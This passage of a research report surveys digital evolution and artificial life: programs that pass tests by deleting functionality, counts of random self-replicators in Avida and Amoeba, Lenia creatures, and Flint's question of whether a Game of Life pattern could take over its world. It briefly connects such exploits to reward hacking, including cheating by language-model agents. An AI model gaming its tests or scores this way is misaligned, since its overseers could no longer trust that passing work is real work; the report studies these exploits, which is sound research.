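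Selection therefore adapted the lineage, which produced organisms with this exploit. The exploit is not evidence of an inner optimizer, because an organism needs only a fixed conditional instruction to stop on certain inputs, with no search or learning. For the same reason, conditional halting in the Z80 machine-code programs of a 2026 experiment, described below, is not by itself evidence of an inner optimizer.

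Exploits don't require evolution. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality from a program, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way or making a function return early. In a set of 105 defects, GenProg had found patches that actually passed the tests for 18, and Kali found them for 27. Kali correctly repaired only three of those 27. Programs that pass by doing less are easy to find, whether the search uses selection or works through a list of deletions.

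### How common exploits are

Lehman and colleagues provide good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of digital evolution. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors had first-hand knowledge, and the organizers describe the result as fact-checked. But the collection can't show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the experiments without one. The organizers asked for surprises and favoured the most striking. Researchers also usually fix such problems and publish only the final, successful run, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they are surprised.

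*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* argues that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a flaw in the measure than to achieve what the experimenter wanted. It calls discovering such a mismatch "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners." Experienced researchers get better at anticipating exploits, according to the paper, but still run into them in new simulations. It recommends watching evolved solutions in action and deliberately looking for ways an individual could take advantage of harmless-looking design choices. It also connects these cases to reward hacking in artificial intelligence, which now includes cheating by language-model agents.

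Program repair is one of the few areas where researchers have counted exploits and real solutions. GenProg's creators had reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues found that for 37 of those 55, no reported patch gave correct output even on the test inputs. Some tests had checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. The other 18 defects had patches that passed a proper check, but GenProg had correctly repaired only two of them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting a function or cutting it short. These figures cover one tool and one set of defects, so they don't give a general rate, but they show that exploits can far outnumber real solutions.

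Closing a loophole leads to the intended behaviour only if the search can find that behaviour. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that the bad patches failed, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It found no patches. For the web server and the sorting program, by contrast, more tests led to better repairs. GenProg's changes may have been unable to produce correct patches. The search may also have failed because most of the defects caused only one test to fail, so the score gave no credit for partial progress.

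GenProg's creators accept that tests are incomplete, but they object to treating every deletion as a failure. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a repair to a web server's PHP software that closed a security hole but removed the server's ability to replace single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. An operator facing an attack at night might accept that repair even though it would be unacceptable to a programmer who needed the missing function.

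The same ambiguity appears in Avida. In one trail-following experiment, programs lost points for stepping off the trail but couldn't sense where it ended. One program evolved to count its steps and stop exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues list this among the elegant solutions, although it relied on a fixed trail length, much as the food-and-poison networks relied on a fixed order. The networks' shortcut counts as an exploit because their designers wanted to study learning, and the shortcut made learning unnecessary.

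## How rare replicators are among random programs, 1996–2017

*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports that Avida experiments normally start from a hand-written replicator, partly because the system's designers assumed self-replicators were too rare to find at random. In the 1980s, Rasmussen's group tried random code and got little from it until they added a working replicator. From 1996 on, other researchers had more success with random starts, and they could eventually count every replicator of a given length in Avida.

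### Amoeba

In 1996 Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories reported that replicators had appeared in Amoeba, a Tierra-like system that he filled with random code. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a description of the experiment from New Scientist. The memory had 1,000 slots, of which 300 started empty and 700 held strings of 1 to 25 instructions, drawn at random from a set of 16. The computer ran each string, and a routine called the "reaper" kept removing strings and creating new ones.

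Most of the strings did nothing interesting, but occasionally one moved or copied a piece of code into another slot. In 3% of these cases, the result was a string that could copy itself. The 3% is a share of the cases in which code was moved or copied, not of all random strings.

Reggia, Lohn and Chou (1998) point out in *Self-Replicating Structures* that longer random strings were more likely to become replicators, and that the replicators grew shorter after they appeared. Tyler objected that Pargellis had supplied meaningful instructions, a way of stringing them together and a machine to run them, which is far more than anyone has shown a chemical soup could provide. This is a good reason not to treat Amoeba as a model of early chemistry, but Amoeba did show that a replicator can form in a soup of programs without anyone writing it.

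Pargellis kept the instruction set small to limit the number of combinations. A particular string of five instructions turns up about once in a million tries with a set of 16, and about once in 34 million with a set of 32. He later used a set of 32, chosen so that a random string would need nine essential instructions to replicate. Pargellis (2000), in *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World*, reports that colonies formed whose members got by with only seven, by sharing instruction pointers, which mark the next instruction to run, with their neighbours.

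### Loops from loose components

In 1997 Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia of the University of Maryland published a cellular automaton in which replicating loops form from a random start. Each cell has eight bits and therefore 256 possible states, compared with eight states for Langton's loop. Chou (1996), in *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space*, divides the eight bits into four fields:

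| Field | Bits | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 4 | The cell's contents, such as a piece of channel or a signal |
| Special | 2 | Unusual events, such as branching or dissolving |
| Growth | 1 | A stimulus that can make a loop's offspring larger |
| Bound | 1 | Whether the cell belongs to a loop |

At first every component is loose. Loose components appear and disappear by the Game of Life's rules, and the contents of a new one depend on its neighbours. This keeps shuffling them until four happen to form the smallest loop, in this or a rotated position:

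```
O O
L >
```

Here O is a piece of channel, > is a signal to extend and L is a signal to turn left. When exactly this pattern appears, a special case in the rules sets the bound bit in all four cells at once. From then on, the cells follow a separate set of rules that makes them grow an arm and copy themselves, much as Langton's loop does. In one run the pattern appeared at step 8, and by step 51 there were four loops.

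The pattern isn't hard to find. A loose component can be O, L or > pointing in one of four directions. If these six possibilities are equally common, a filled two-by-two square matches in one of its four rotations with probability

4 × (1/6)⁴ = 1/324

Life's rules also produce such squares often, because a two-by-two block is stable. Loops emerged in 80 of Chou's 81 runs. In the other run, on a small grid with 10% of its cells filled, all activity stopped at step 95.

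Once formed, the loops could grow. A dissolving loop usually leaves a growth bit behind, and another loop that picks it up while branching produces larger offspring. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells, the largest loops grew from two cells across to ten by step 3,500. Large loops then collided and dissolved, and small ones formed again from the debris. In Amoeba, by contrast, replicators started long and became shorter. Reggia and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having written their rules by hand.

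Most of the replication was built into those rules. They switch on the first loop, clear loose components from around it, dissolve damaged loops and handle copying at every size. The smallest loop needed extra rules because its signals run so close together. The loops meet Langton's standard, since their own signals direct the copying. But random shuffling only has to arrange four cells, so the 80 successes provide little evidence about how easily replication arises under rules that weren't designed for it.

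### Counting replicators in Avida

Avida's rules also help with copying, but its programs are strings of instructions that a computer can generate and test one at a time. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26, and found 58 replicators. One of Avida's standard hand-written ancestors is also 15 instructions long. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

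To count as a replicator, a program of length *L* had to divide before running 20*L* instructions, and its offspring had to be able to replicate too. Many programs failed because they divided into two programs that couldn't replicate. The offspring didn't have to be exact copies, and most replicators produced offspring of a different length.

So many replicators turned up because most of a program's instructions can vary without stopping it from copying. Adami (2014), in *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life*, links the odds to the amount of information that copying requires. Suppose there are *D* different instructions. There are then *D*ᴸ sequences of length *L*, and *N* of them replicate. If copying required particular instructions in exactly *k* positions and allowed anything in the others, *N* would equal *D*ᴸ⁻ᵏ, and *k* would equal *L* − log_D *N*. Real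 programs are less tidy, since a position may allow several instructions or depend on another position, but the same formula gives an equivalent number of fixed positions:

*I* = *L* − log_D *N*

The chance that a random sequence replicates is the number of replicators divided by the number of sequences:

*N* / *D*ᴸ = *D*⁻ᴵ

For eight instructions, the exact value of *N* is known. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, generated all 26⁸ sequences, about 209 billion, and found that 914 of them replicate. The information needed is therefore

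*I* = 8 − log₂₆ 914 = 8 − 2.09 = 5.91

and the chance per random sequence is 26^(−5.91), or about one in 228 million. In other words, finding a replicator of this length is about as hard as getting six instructions exactly right. An earlier random sample had given nearly the same answer, with six replicators in a billion sequences where the full count predicts between four and five.

C G and colleagues also tested every seven-instruction sequence and found no replicators, and Adami and LaBar had already ruled out lengths five and six. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map...*, extended the full count to nine instructions. The results for longer programs come from Adami and LaBar's random samples:

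| Length | Sequences tested | Replicators | About one in | Information *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All 8 billion | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 228 million | 5.9 |
| 9 | All 5.4 trillion | 36,171 | 150 million | 5.8 |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 17 million | 5.1 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 9 million | 4.9 |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | 18 million | 5.1 |

Replicators are about 13 times more common among programs of 15 instructions than among programs of 8, even though there are eight billion times as many possible sequences. A short piece of working code can sit in more places in a longer program, just as a given word is more likely to appear in a long string of random letters than in a short one. Pargellis had seen a similar effect in Amoeba. Replicators appear to become rarer again at 100 instructions. Adami and LaBar suggest this is because a long program is more likely to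 contain an instruction that prevents copying.

### How the replicators cluster

The 914 shortest replicators form 41 separate clusters if those that differ in a single instruction are linked. The 13 largest clusters contain almost 96% of these replicators, while 20 clusters contain just one each. The nine-instruction replicators are also concentrated, with 87% of them in the four largest groups, according to *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021). They differ greatly in how well they tolerate mutation. The most robust can still copy itself after 74 of the 225 possible single-instruction changes, but the most fragile cannot do so after any of them.

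The eight-instruction replicators come in two types, named after pairs of instructions they contain. About three quarters are the *fg* type and the rest are the *hc* type. No cluster contains both, so a lineage that stays at eight instructions and changes one instruction at a time can't move between the types without passing through programs that don't replicate.

A replicator's type affects what can evolve from it later. C G and colleagues started ten populations from each of the 914 replicators and rewarded the nine logic functions used in the EQU experiment. Almost all the replicators evolved to copy themselves faster, but only *fg* replicators evolved any of the logic functions. If a single replicator had arisen by chance in this world, it would have had roughly a one in four chance of being the type that evolved none of them.

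The outcome is more predictable if many replicators arise together. The researchers put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population. In 131 of 200 runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of the same three *fg* replicators, which had the highest fitness at the start. C G and colleagues conclude that chance plays only a minor role in early evolution. That holds for the mixed populations, but the single-replicator experiment shows that chance could matter a great deal when replicators are rare, as they appear to be from the researchers' own count.

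### Uneven instruction frequencies

These odds apply when all 26 instructions are equally common. Adami and LaBar also counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators and generated another billion 15-instruction programs with those frequencies. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many.

Small changes in frequency can have such a large effect because they multiply. If copying requires five particular instructions in the right places, and each becomes three times as common, the chance of getting them all right rises by a factor of 3⁵ = 243.

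Adami and LaBar derive a general estimate from the evenness of the frequencies. If instruction *i* has frequency *p*ᵢ, let

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log_D *p*ᵢ

*H* is 1 when all instructions are equally common and lower when some are favoured. Sequences generated with uneven frequencies mostly come from a set of about *D*^(*LH*) sequences, instead of the full *D*^*L*. If this smaller set still contains the replicators, the odds improve by a factor of

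*D*^*L* / *D*^(*LH*) = *D*^(*L*(1 − *H*))

The frequencies from the 58 replicators give *H* = 0.91, which predicts an improvement of about 81 times. The measured improvement was three times larger, probably because the estimate treats every position alike and ignores combinations of instructions that work together.

Uneven frequencies help only if they favour the right instructions. Leaving out the instruction that splits off the offspring would lower *H* but make replication impossible. Even frequencies taken from real replicators work less well for programs of a different length. Among 100 million eight-instruction programs, Adami and LaBar found 230 replicators when they used frequencies from eight-instruction replicators, but only about 16 when they used frequencies from 15-instruction replicators. With equal frequencies, they would have expected fewer than one.

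They had to find replicators before they could favour the right instructions, so the experiment doesn't explain how a helpful bias could arise without replicators. They suggest that molecules that help form other molecules could change which building blocks are common, and that in some chemistries this might make replicators inevitable. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) reports such a process in Amoeba. Some instructions become more common than others, then short blocks of code spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combine into replicators. In a soup where programs can copy pieces of code, a replicator may therefore appear much sooner than one would expect from the odds that a single random program is a replicator.

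### What Avida's instructions supply

All 914 of the shortest replicators contain the same three instructions. One reserves memory for the offspring, one copies a single instruction and moves both the reading and writing positions forward, and one splits off the finished offspring. On a simpler substrate, a program might need several instructions to do the work of each of these. In the soup of 64-byte programs described at the start, copying a byte and moving both heads takes three separate commands. Because there are 26 instructions to choose from, each additional instruction that must be exactly right makes a replicator 26 times rarer. Researchers have since sampled random programs from the 64-byte soup directly, as described below.

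An instruction set can also make replication far easier. If one of 26 instructions made the system duplicate the whole program, as in the trail-following experiments, about 44% of random 15-instruction programs would contain it. Adami and LaBar make the same point and note that the meanings of Avida's instructions have changed over the years, so even within Avida the odds apply only to the version they tested. The odds don't carry over from one substrate to another, but C G and colleagues expect replicators in other systems to cluster in much the same way, even if they are much rarer. Their evidence is a resemblance to RNA, where functional sequences also form separate clusters.

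The Avida counts also leave out programs that replicate only with help, because the computer tested each program alone. Tierra's parasites would have failed such a test, and so, presumably, would the members of Amoeba's seven-instruction colonies. Each member needs seven essential instructions instead of nine, from a set of 32, so it is about 32² = 1,024 times more likely to arise by chance, but suitable neighbours must also arise beside it.

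## Structures that persist and steer in cellular automata, 2019–2025

Avida's programs have a copy instruction, and the rules behind Chou and Reggia's loops trigger copying as soon as four cells line up. The Game of Life's rule only determines whether a cell is live or dead at the next step, so a structure there can copy or repair itself only through many cells acting together. Since 2019, researchers have used automated searches to look for such structures in worlds without built-in copying.

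### A two-state rule with replicators

*Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) describes the Outlier, a rule with only two cell states under which replicators form from random starts. As in Life, a cell's next state depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, but it also depends on which neighbours are live, not just how many. These nine cells can be live or dead in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Yang required each rule to treat a neighbourhood and its quarter turns alike, which sorts the 512 patterns into 140 groups. A rule assigns a live or dead result to each group, so there are 2¹⁴⁰ possible rules, or about 10⁴².

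Yang was looking for open-ended evolution, in which a world keeps producing new and more complex behaviour, and never scored rules on self-replication. The search used genetic programming, which evolves small programs. Each rule was a chain of logical operations that took the nine cells' states as input and produced the cell's next state. Testing one rule often took hundreds of billions of cell updates, so it mattered that a computer can apply such a chain to thousands of cells at once.

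The first fitness functions measured patterns in space and time, but rules kept "cheating" by scoring high with simple behaviour, although Yang doesn't describe individual cases. Yang then switched to *novelty search*, which rewards a rule for differing from the rules already tested. The program took a set of complexity measurements late in each run and scored the rule by its distance from the most similar earlier rules. In 2019 this search flagged the Outlier as unusual enough for a person to look at.

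From a random start under the Outlier, small clusters of live cells form within a hundred steps. Each has at most a few dozen cells and keeps changing shape, and most soon vanish. To trace the survivors, Yang placed clusters that fit in a three-by-three square one at a time on an empty grid. Of the 140 possible starts, all but two die out, and one of those two turns into the other after two steps. This seed cluster changes shape for 143 steps and then reappears, shifted and turned by 90 degrees, among other clusters that it has thrown off. The same thing happens after another 143 steps. Any copy with enough empty space around it repeats the sequence.

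The copies soon crowd one another, which breaks up the 143-step cycle. But by step 391, the clusters make up a larger *formation* of about ten clusters, which copies itself as a whole every 1,556 steps. Formations then line the edges of an expanding, tilted rectangle, and each edge gains one more every 1,556 steps. The debris inside the rectangle doesn't harm them. A formation placed alone on an empty grid also replicates. When Yang placed each of its clusters alone, about half grew into full formations.

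Formations never appear on grids smaller than 512 by 512 cells. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, they are likely only when between 2% and 15% of cells start live. With fewer live cells, the grid will probably end up empty, and with more, it will probably end in disorder. If two seeds start too close together, their clusters collide before a formation can develop. When a finished formation hits another structure outside its own rectangle, it breaks down into clusters, which interact chaotically until they fill the grid.

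The formations replicate themselves but don't evolve. They all follow the same course, and a collision leaves only debris, whereas collisions between Sayama's evoloops could leave a working variant. Yang names adaptation and resistance to collisions as what to look for next. Yang also could not tell whether particular clusters have particular functions in copying. Langton assigned a function to each of his loop's eight cell states, but an Outlier cell has only two states.

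### Why the Outlier gives no base rate

The Outlier was the only rule with replicating formations among the few hundred thousand that Yang examined. The proportion among all possible rules may differ, because Yang's sample was not random. Selection favoured descendants of rules that had scored well, and writing rules as chains of operations made some far more likely to come up than others.

A single success would be weak evidence even in a random sample. For example, one success in 300,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate from about one in 54,000 to one in 12 million (a 95% interval). A search can also miss replicators. On a 256 by 256 grid, the Outlier itself would have looked like any other rule that ends in disorder or an empty grid.

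Yang also changed the Outlier's result for one group of neighbourhoods at a time, and none of the altered rules produced replicating formations, whereas Avida's most robust replicators tolerate many single changes. As Yang says, testing only the rules closest to the Outlier shows very little about how common such replicating rules are among the rest of the 2¹⁴⁰ possible rules.

### Lenia's update rule

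Gliders in Life rarely survive collisions, and neither do most moving patterns in Lenia, a smoothly varying automaton. Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced it in *Lenia* (2018), which reports more than 400 "species" of pattern in 18 families, many found by evolution with a person choosing the parents. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020) added multiple simultaneous rules and multiple layers of cells, and a partly automated search then found patterns that replicate themselves.

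Each Lenia cell holds a number from 0 to 1 in place of Life's dead or live. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which describes a later variant, gives the basic update in these steps:

1. Take a weighted average, *u*, of the cells within a certain radius. The set of weights, called the kernel, usually forms one or more rings.
2. Convert *u* into a growth value between −1 and 1 with a bell-shaped curve that peaks at *μ* and has width *σ*:

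   *G*(*u*) = 2 exp(−(*u* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1

3. Add a small fraction of the growth, 1/*T*, to the cell. If the result is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.

Suppose that *μ* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.05 and *T* = 10, and that a cell currently holds 0.5:

| Average around the cell | Growth | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | −0.73 | 0.43 |

As in the Game of Life, a cell declines if its surroundings are too empty or too full. A pattern moves by growing at the front and decaying at the back, so a small disturbance can make it vanish or spread without limit.

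### A search for creatures that survive obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for Lenia rules whose moving patterns survive collisions. They added a second layer of cells for obstacles and a fixed rule that removes matter from any cell containing an obstacle. Nothing else connects the two layers, so a pattern can detect an obstacle only by touch, when the obstacle deforms it.

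The creature's own layer has ten kernel-and-growth rules, controlled by 132 numbers. The search adjusted 130 of these numbers together with the starting pattern, a square of 40 by 40 cells, so it was shaping the creature's physics as well as its initial body. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), a preprint with the same title, sets out the procedure:

1. Try 40 random settings and record where the centre of each resulting pattern is after 50 steps.
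2. Choose a goal position on the grid, usually a little beyond the places that earlier patterns have reached.
3. Take the stored setting that came closest to this goal without vanishing or exploding. Four times out of five, mutate it at random.
4. Run it for 50 steps and compare the final grid with a small disc drawn at the goal. Work backwards through the steps to calculate how each number affected the mismatch, and change them all slightly to reduce it. Repeat this 125 times, or 15 times if the setting was mutated, with obstacles in new places each time.
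5. Test the result on 20 obstacle layouts, store it with the average position it reached, and return to step 2. Stop after 120 rounds.

Step 4 is gradient descent, which also trains neural networks. It works here because Lenia's numbers vary smoothly, whereas a Life cell can only switch between on and off. But it is useful only if the pattern already overlaps the disc, so the goals have to move away gradually. The patterns started on the left of the grid, and the obstacles were all in the right half. Early goals therefore rewarded holding together and moving, and later ones rewarded doing both while colliding with obstacles. Researchers call such a sequence of increasingly hard tasks a curriculum.

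Hamon and colleagues call a pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if it passes three tests in runs of 2,000 steps, 40 times as long as those in the search. It has to stay in one piece without vanishing or exploding, it has to travel a minimum distance, and it has to survive at least 95% of 50 runs among 24 obstacles, one of them placed directly in its path. They ran the whole search ten times and compared it with random settings:

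| | Goal-directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Settings kept for testing | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Sensorimotor agents | 261 | 20 |

For the same number of simulations, the goal-directed search found 13 times as many agents. The share of settings that succeeded (16% against 0.02%) exaggerates its advantage, because each of its 1,600 settings took about 73 simulations to produce. Nine of its ten runs found at least one agent, but two of them together found 183 of the 261 agents.

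Unlike the Outlier, the random search provides a base rate of roughly one agent per 6,000 settings. This rate applies only to settings drawn evenly from the ranges the researchers chose, with their obstacles and their definition of an agent.

Hamon and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed. Patterns trained without obstacles were faster but much less robust. When random mutation replaced gradient descent, most patterns vanished or exploded. Sampling goals evenly from the whole grid produced 110 moving patterns instead of 486, because most of the goals were unreachable.

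### What the creatures can withstand

The researchers then tested the ten best agents from each search in conditions that the search hadn't included. They also tested ten patterns from the original Lenia papers, which people had found partly by hand. The figures are average survival rates:

| Test | Goal-directed | Random | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
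| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Creature shrunk to 15% of its size | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Strong random noise at every step | 3% | 18% | 56% |

The three groups perform almost equally well among stationary obstacles, since the researchers had picked the best of each. The goal-directed agents do clearly better than the others when obstacles move. They are also much faster, averaging 1.94 cells per step among obstacles, compared with 0.53 for patterns from the random search and 0.34 for the earlier patterns. Under strong noise the order reverses, and the earlier patterns survive best. Training against one kind of disturbance therefore made the agents robust to some others, such as a change of scale, but not to all.

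The agents showed some behaviour that the search had never rewarded. Several copies of an agent can share a grid without merging, and some pairs travel together, separate around an obstacle and rejoin. Occasionally, a collision between two agents produces a third, which moves and avoids obstacles like the original two. Hamon and colleagues suspect this happens when one agent is regrowing after hitting a wall, and extra matter from the other splits off and develops into a complete body. This is a kind of replication, but it depends on a chance collision.

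The researchers could also lead an agent around the grid. They added a third kind of cell and tried random rules for how these cells affect the agent until one attracted it. The agent then followed a disc of these cells wherever the experimenter moved it. The extra rule sometimes killed the agent or made it explode.

### The search or the creature

The search algorithm did the optimizing that produced these creatures. It chose goals, measured how far each result fell short, and changed the automaton's rule to reduce the difference. The goal position existed only in the scoring program, and the creatures had no access to it. After the search, they ran under a fixed rule.

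The finished creature, however, regains its shape after many kinds of damage, so it is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, with an intact moving body as the target. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a creature in an experiment without obstacles, it regrew and turned in a new direction. No central controller is involved, since every cell follows the same rule. The experiment is good evidence that deformation causes the turn, but it doesn't prove that turning helps the creature survive, because the turn could be a side effect of regrowth.

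Hamon and colleagues describe this as a primitive form of agency. In this report's terms, a creature that corrects its shape and perhaps its course is an inner optimizer only in the weak sense that includes thermostats. The experiments give no evidence that it learns or compares alternatives. If obstacles began to add matter instead of removing it, the creature would probably die or explode, and only a new search could adapt it.

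The experiment shows that robust creatures exist in Lenia and that an outside search can find them efficiently. It does not show whether a world could produce them without such a search. Hamon and colleagues list evolution "without any outer algorithm" as a future aim. They see promise in *Flow-Lenia*, which conserves the total amount of matter, so several species can live in one grid under different rules and compete for that matter.

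### Searching by appearance

Yang's and Hamon's searches relied on measurements people devised for one kind of world. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, instead used CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions. Their method, ASAL, turns the state of a simulation into a picture and scores it with CLIP. ASAL can search for worlds that match a written description, worlds that keep looking new, or a varied collection of worlds.

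The second kind of search covered every two-state rule that depends only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. There are only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of these, so ASAL could score them all, and Conway's Life ranked in the top 5%. Kumar and colleagues didn't run this kind of search on Lenia, because early experiments suggested that Lenia soon stops producing anything new.

They also asked for a world that looks like "one cell" and later like "two cells", and they say the resulting rule enables self-replication. The evidence for this is thin, because the score depends on whether the later picture shows two cell-like shapes, not on whether the second one can divide in turn.

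### Flint's control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether a pattern could spread, withstand what it meets, and take over a world full of random matter. The Outlier's formations spread across a grid but can't withstand what they meet, while Hamon's creatures withstand a lot without changing their surroundings.

In a thought experiment, an engineer chooses the starting state of one corner of a Life board with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. The corner is 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, or one part in 10²⁰ of the board. All the other cells start at random, and the engineer can't see them. Can the engineer fill the corner so that the whole board looks like a smiley face after, say, 10⁶⁰ steps?

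Flint had to refine the question to exclude trivial answers. One reader pointed out that the random part might contain only the same pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The board would then stay symmetric forever and could never show an upright face. Flint therefore asks for success on at least 99% of random fillings. The result only has to come close to the target, because some Life boards can't arise from any earlier board. The target has to be simple to describe, because the corner has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible starting states and the board has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible final ones, so most final boards can't be reached from any given filling.

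This requires a pattern that is robust for a tiny set of targets in almost any context. The task looks very hard because Life structures are so brittle. Changing almost any cell of a working computer built in Life will break it. Flint thinks one plausible solution is to build an AI inside Life, with sensors to detect what lies ahead and a program to decide how to respond. His stronger "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern which comes to control a region much larger than itself must do so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". He excludes explosions by requiring that the pattern be able to produce any simple shape, so it must also be retargetable.

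### Clearing the debris

Readers who knew Life well replied that the random region is less of an opponent than it seems. Oscar Cunningham explained that it soon settles into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. Rival machines are very unlikely to form by chance. A particular arrangement of *n* cells has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of appearing at any given place, so on a board with *A* cells it should turn up at least once only if

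*n* < log₂ *A*

For Flint's 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is about 199 cells, or a square 14 cells on a side. Cunningham's own figure was 20 cells on a side, for a board with 10¹²⁰ cells. The problem is then to clear away the ash and draw the face on the empty board.

Ash is hard to clear. Cunningham slowly fired gliders into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to cut a path through it. The collisions built a "stalagmite of ash" instead, and another reader got the same result with glider guns. A glider gun may also have formed in the ash facing an eater, and removing the eater releases the gun's stream of gliders.

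Dave Greene later reported significant progress, citing experiments from October 2021. He wrote that the technology "isn't entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely to work than before. It wouldn't be foolproof, but he thought it might allow a very slow face-building machine to succeed more than 99% of the time, as Flint's question requires.

If such a machine works, it may not need to be intelligent. A commenter, itaibn0, argued that finding a way to clear ash might take great ingenuity, but the method could then be hard-coded into the starting pattern. The intelligence would be in the design process rather than the machine, as with Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. Another reader, Gurkenglas, proposed walling off the corner, waiting for the chaos to settle, stirring it up repeatedly with gliders until only a few kinds of debris remain, and then sending out probes to identify and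 dismantle each piece. Gurkenglas compared the required programming to ordinary game AI. Cunningham warned that a probe that hits something unexpected will create more debris.

Flint found Gurkenglas's plan plausible and asked how to change the question so that it would bear more directly on our own universe. He replied to itaibn0 that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that eventually rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. He asked why Life would be different, if it is. Itaibn0 answered that the universe is even only at the largest scales, and that intelligence is useful for dealing with the variety at smaller scales, such as stars, planets and raindrops. Ash has very little variety, itaibn0 argued, so one fixed method could work everywhere.

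For random Life boards, this is the better argument, because the designer knows the rules and can predict the ash, and so can do all the learning in advance. One commenter suggested a harder version where the rest of the board has regularities the designer doesn't know, so the pattern has to discover them itself. Success there would be much stronger evidence of an inner optimizer.

The hypothesis also depends on how broadly Flint uses "AI". When a reader objected that trees and bacteria have reshaped the Earth without intelligence, Flint replied that he saw no fundamental difference between them and future AIs. He would call a robot an AI if it could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium. By that standard, a self-spreading pattern that clears ash might count as an AI, but then the hypothesis would no longer imply that the pattern plans or learns.

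### Reversible worlds

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection, that Life lacks two basic features of real physics. Real physical laws are reversible, like some of the automata described earlier, and they conserve quantities such as energy. In Life, a lone cell dies and leaves no trace, so many different boards can lead to the same one, and ash can be cleared only because of this.

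Under a reversible rule, different starting boards always lead to different final boards. The random part of Flint's board has 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible starting states, so succeeding on nearly all of them would require about that many acceptable final boards. A set that large can agree on at most about 10⁴⁰ cells, or one in every 10²⁰, which is far too few to draw a face. The corner can therefore impose only as much order as it started with. Christiano concluded that the task is impossible on average in such a world, and that a pattern could succeed only if its surroundings were favourable, for example mostly empty.

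Flint agreed that a world with these features would be better and asked for suggestions. Cunningham proposed Critters, a reversible automaton that can also support universal computers, though a self-replicator there would need a supply of food. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* takes up the idea and argues that reversibility would also reduce the brittleness seen in Life, because colliding objects can't simply disappear. But a reversible world of finite size must eventually return to its starting state, so a pattern could reach a target and hold it for a very long time, but not forever.

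A commenter on that post recommended Lenia instead, because its structures are sturdier and gradient descent can find them. But standard Lenia lacks both features Christiano asked for. Matter appears and disappears freely, and setting out-of-range cell values to 0 or 1 erases information about the cells' past.

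## Replicators from random program soups, 2024–2026

Replicators often come to fill the soup of 64-byte programs described at the start, even though it has no fitness function and no hand-written ancestor. Unlike the Lenia experiments and the search that found the Outlier, it also has no program outside the simulated world that tests many candidates and keeps the promising ones. The soup's creators, most of them at Google, concluded in 2024 that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite one another. In July 2026, members of the same team reported that well-chosen random sampling finds replicators faster.

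### One replicator, step by step

The soup's programs use a language called BFF, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues adapted from Brainfuck, a language known for its extreme minimalism. Brainfuck has commands for reading input and printing output. BFF replaces them with commands that copy bytes along the tape, so a program can affect only itself and its neighbour. With the two heads labelled A and B, the ten commands are:

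```
<  >   move head A left or right
{  }   move head B left or right
-  +   lower or raise the byte under head A by one
.      copy the byte under head A to head B's position
,      copy the byte under head B to head A's position
[      if the byte under head A is zero, jump to the matching ]
]      if the byte under head A is not zero, jump back to the matching [
```

The machine skips the other 246 byte values, so a random 64-byte program contains only two or three commands on average, and most early interactions change little or nothing.

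The team took a replicator from one run and tidied it by grouping its commands together and replacing the bytes that did nothing with spaces. It then had eight characters at each end and 48 spaces between them:

```
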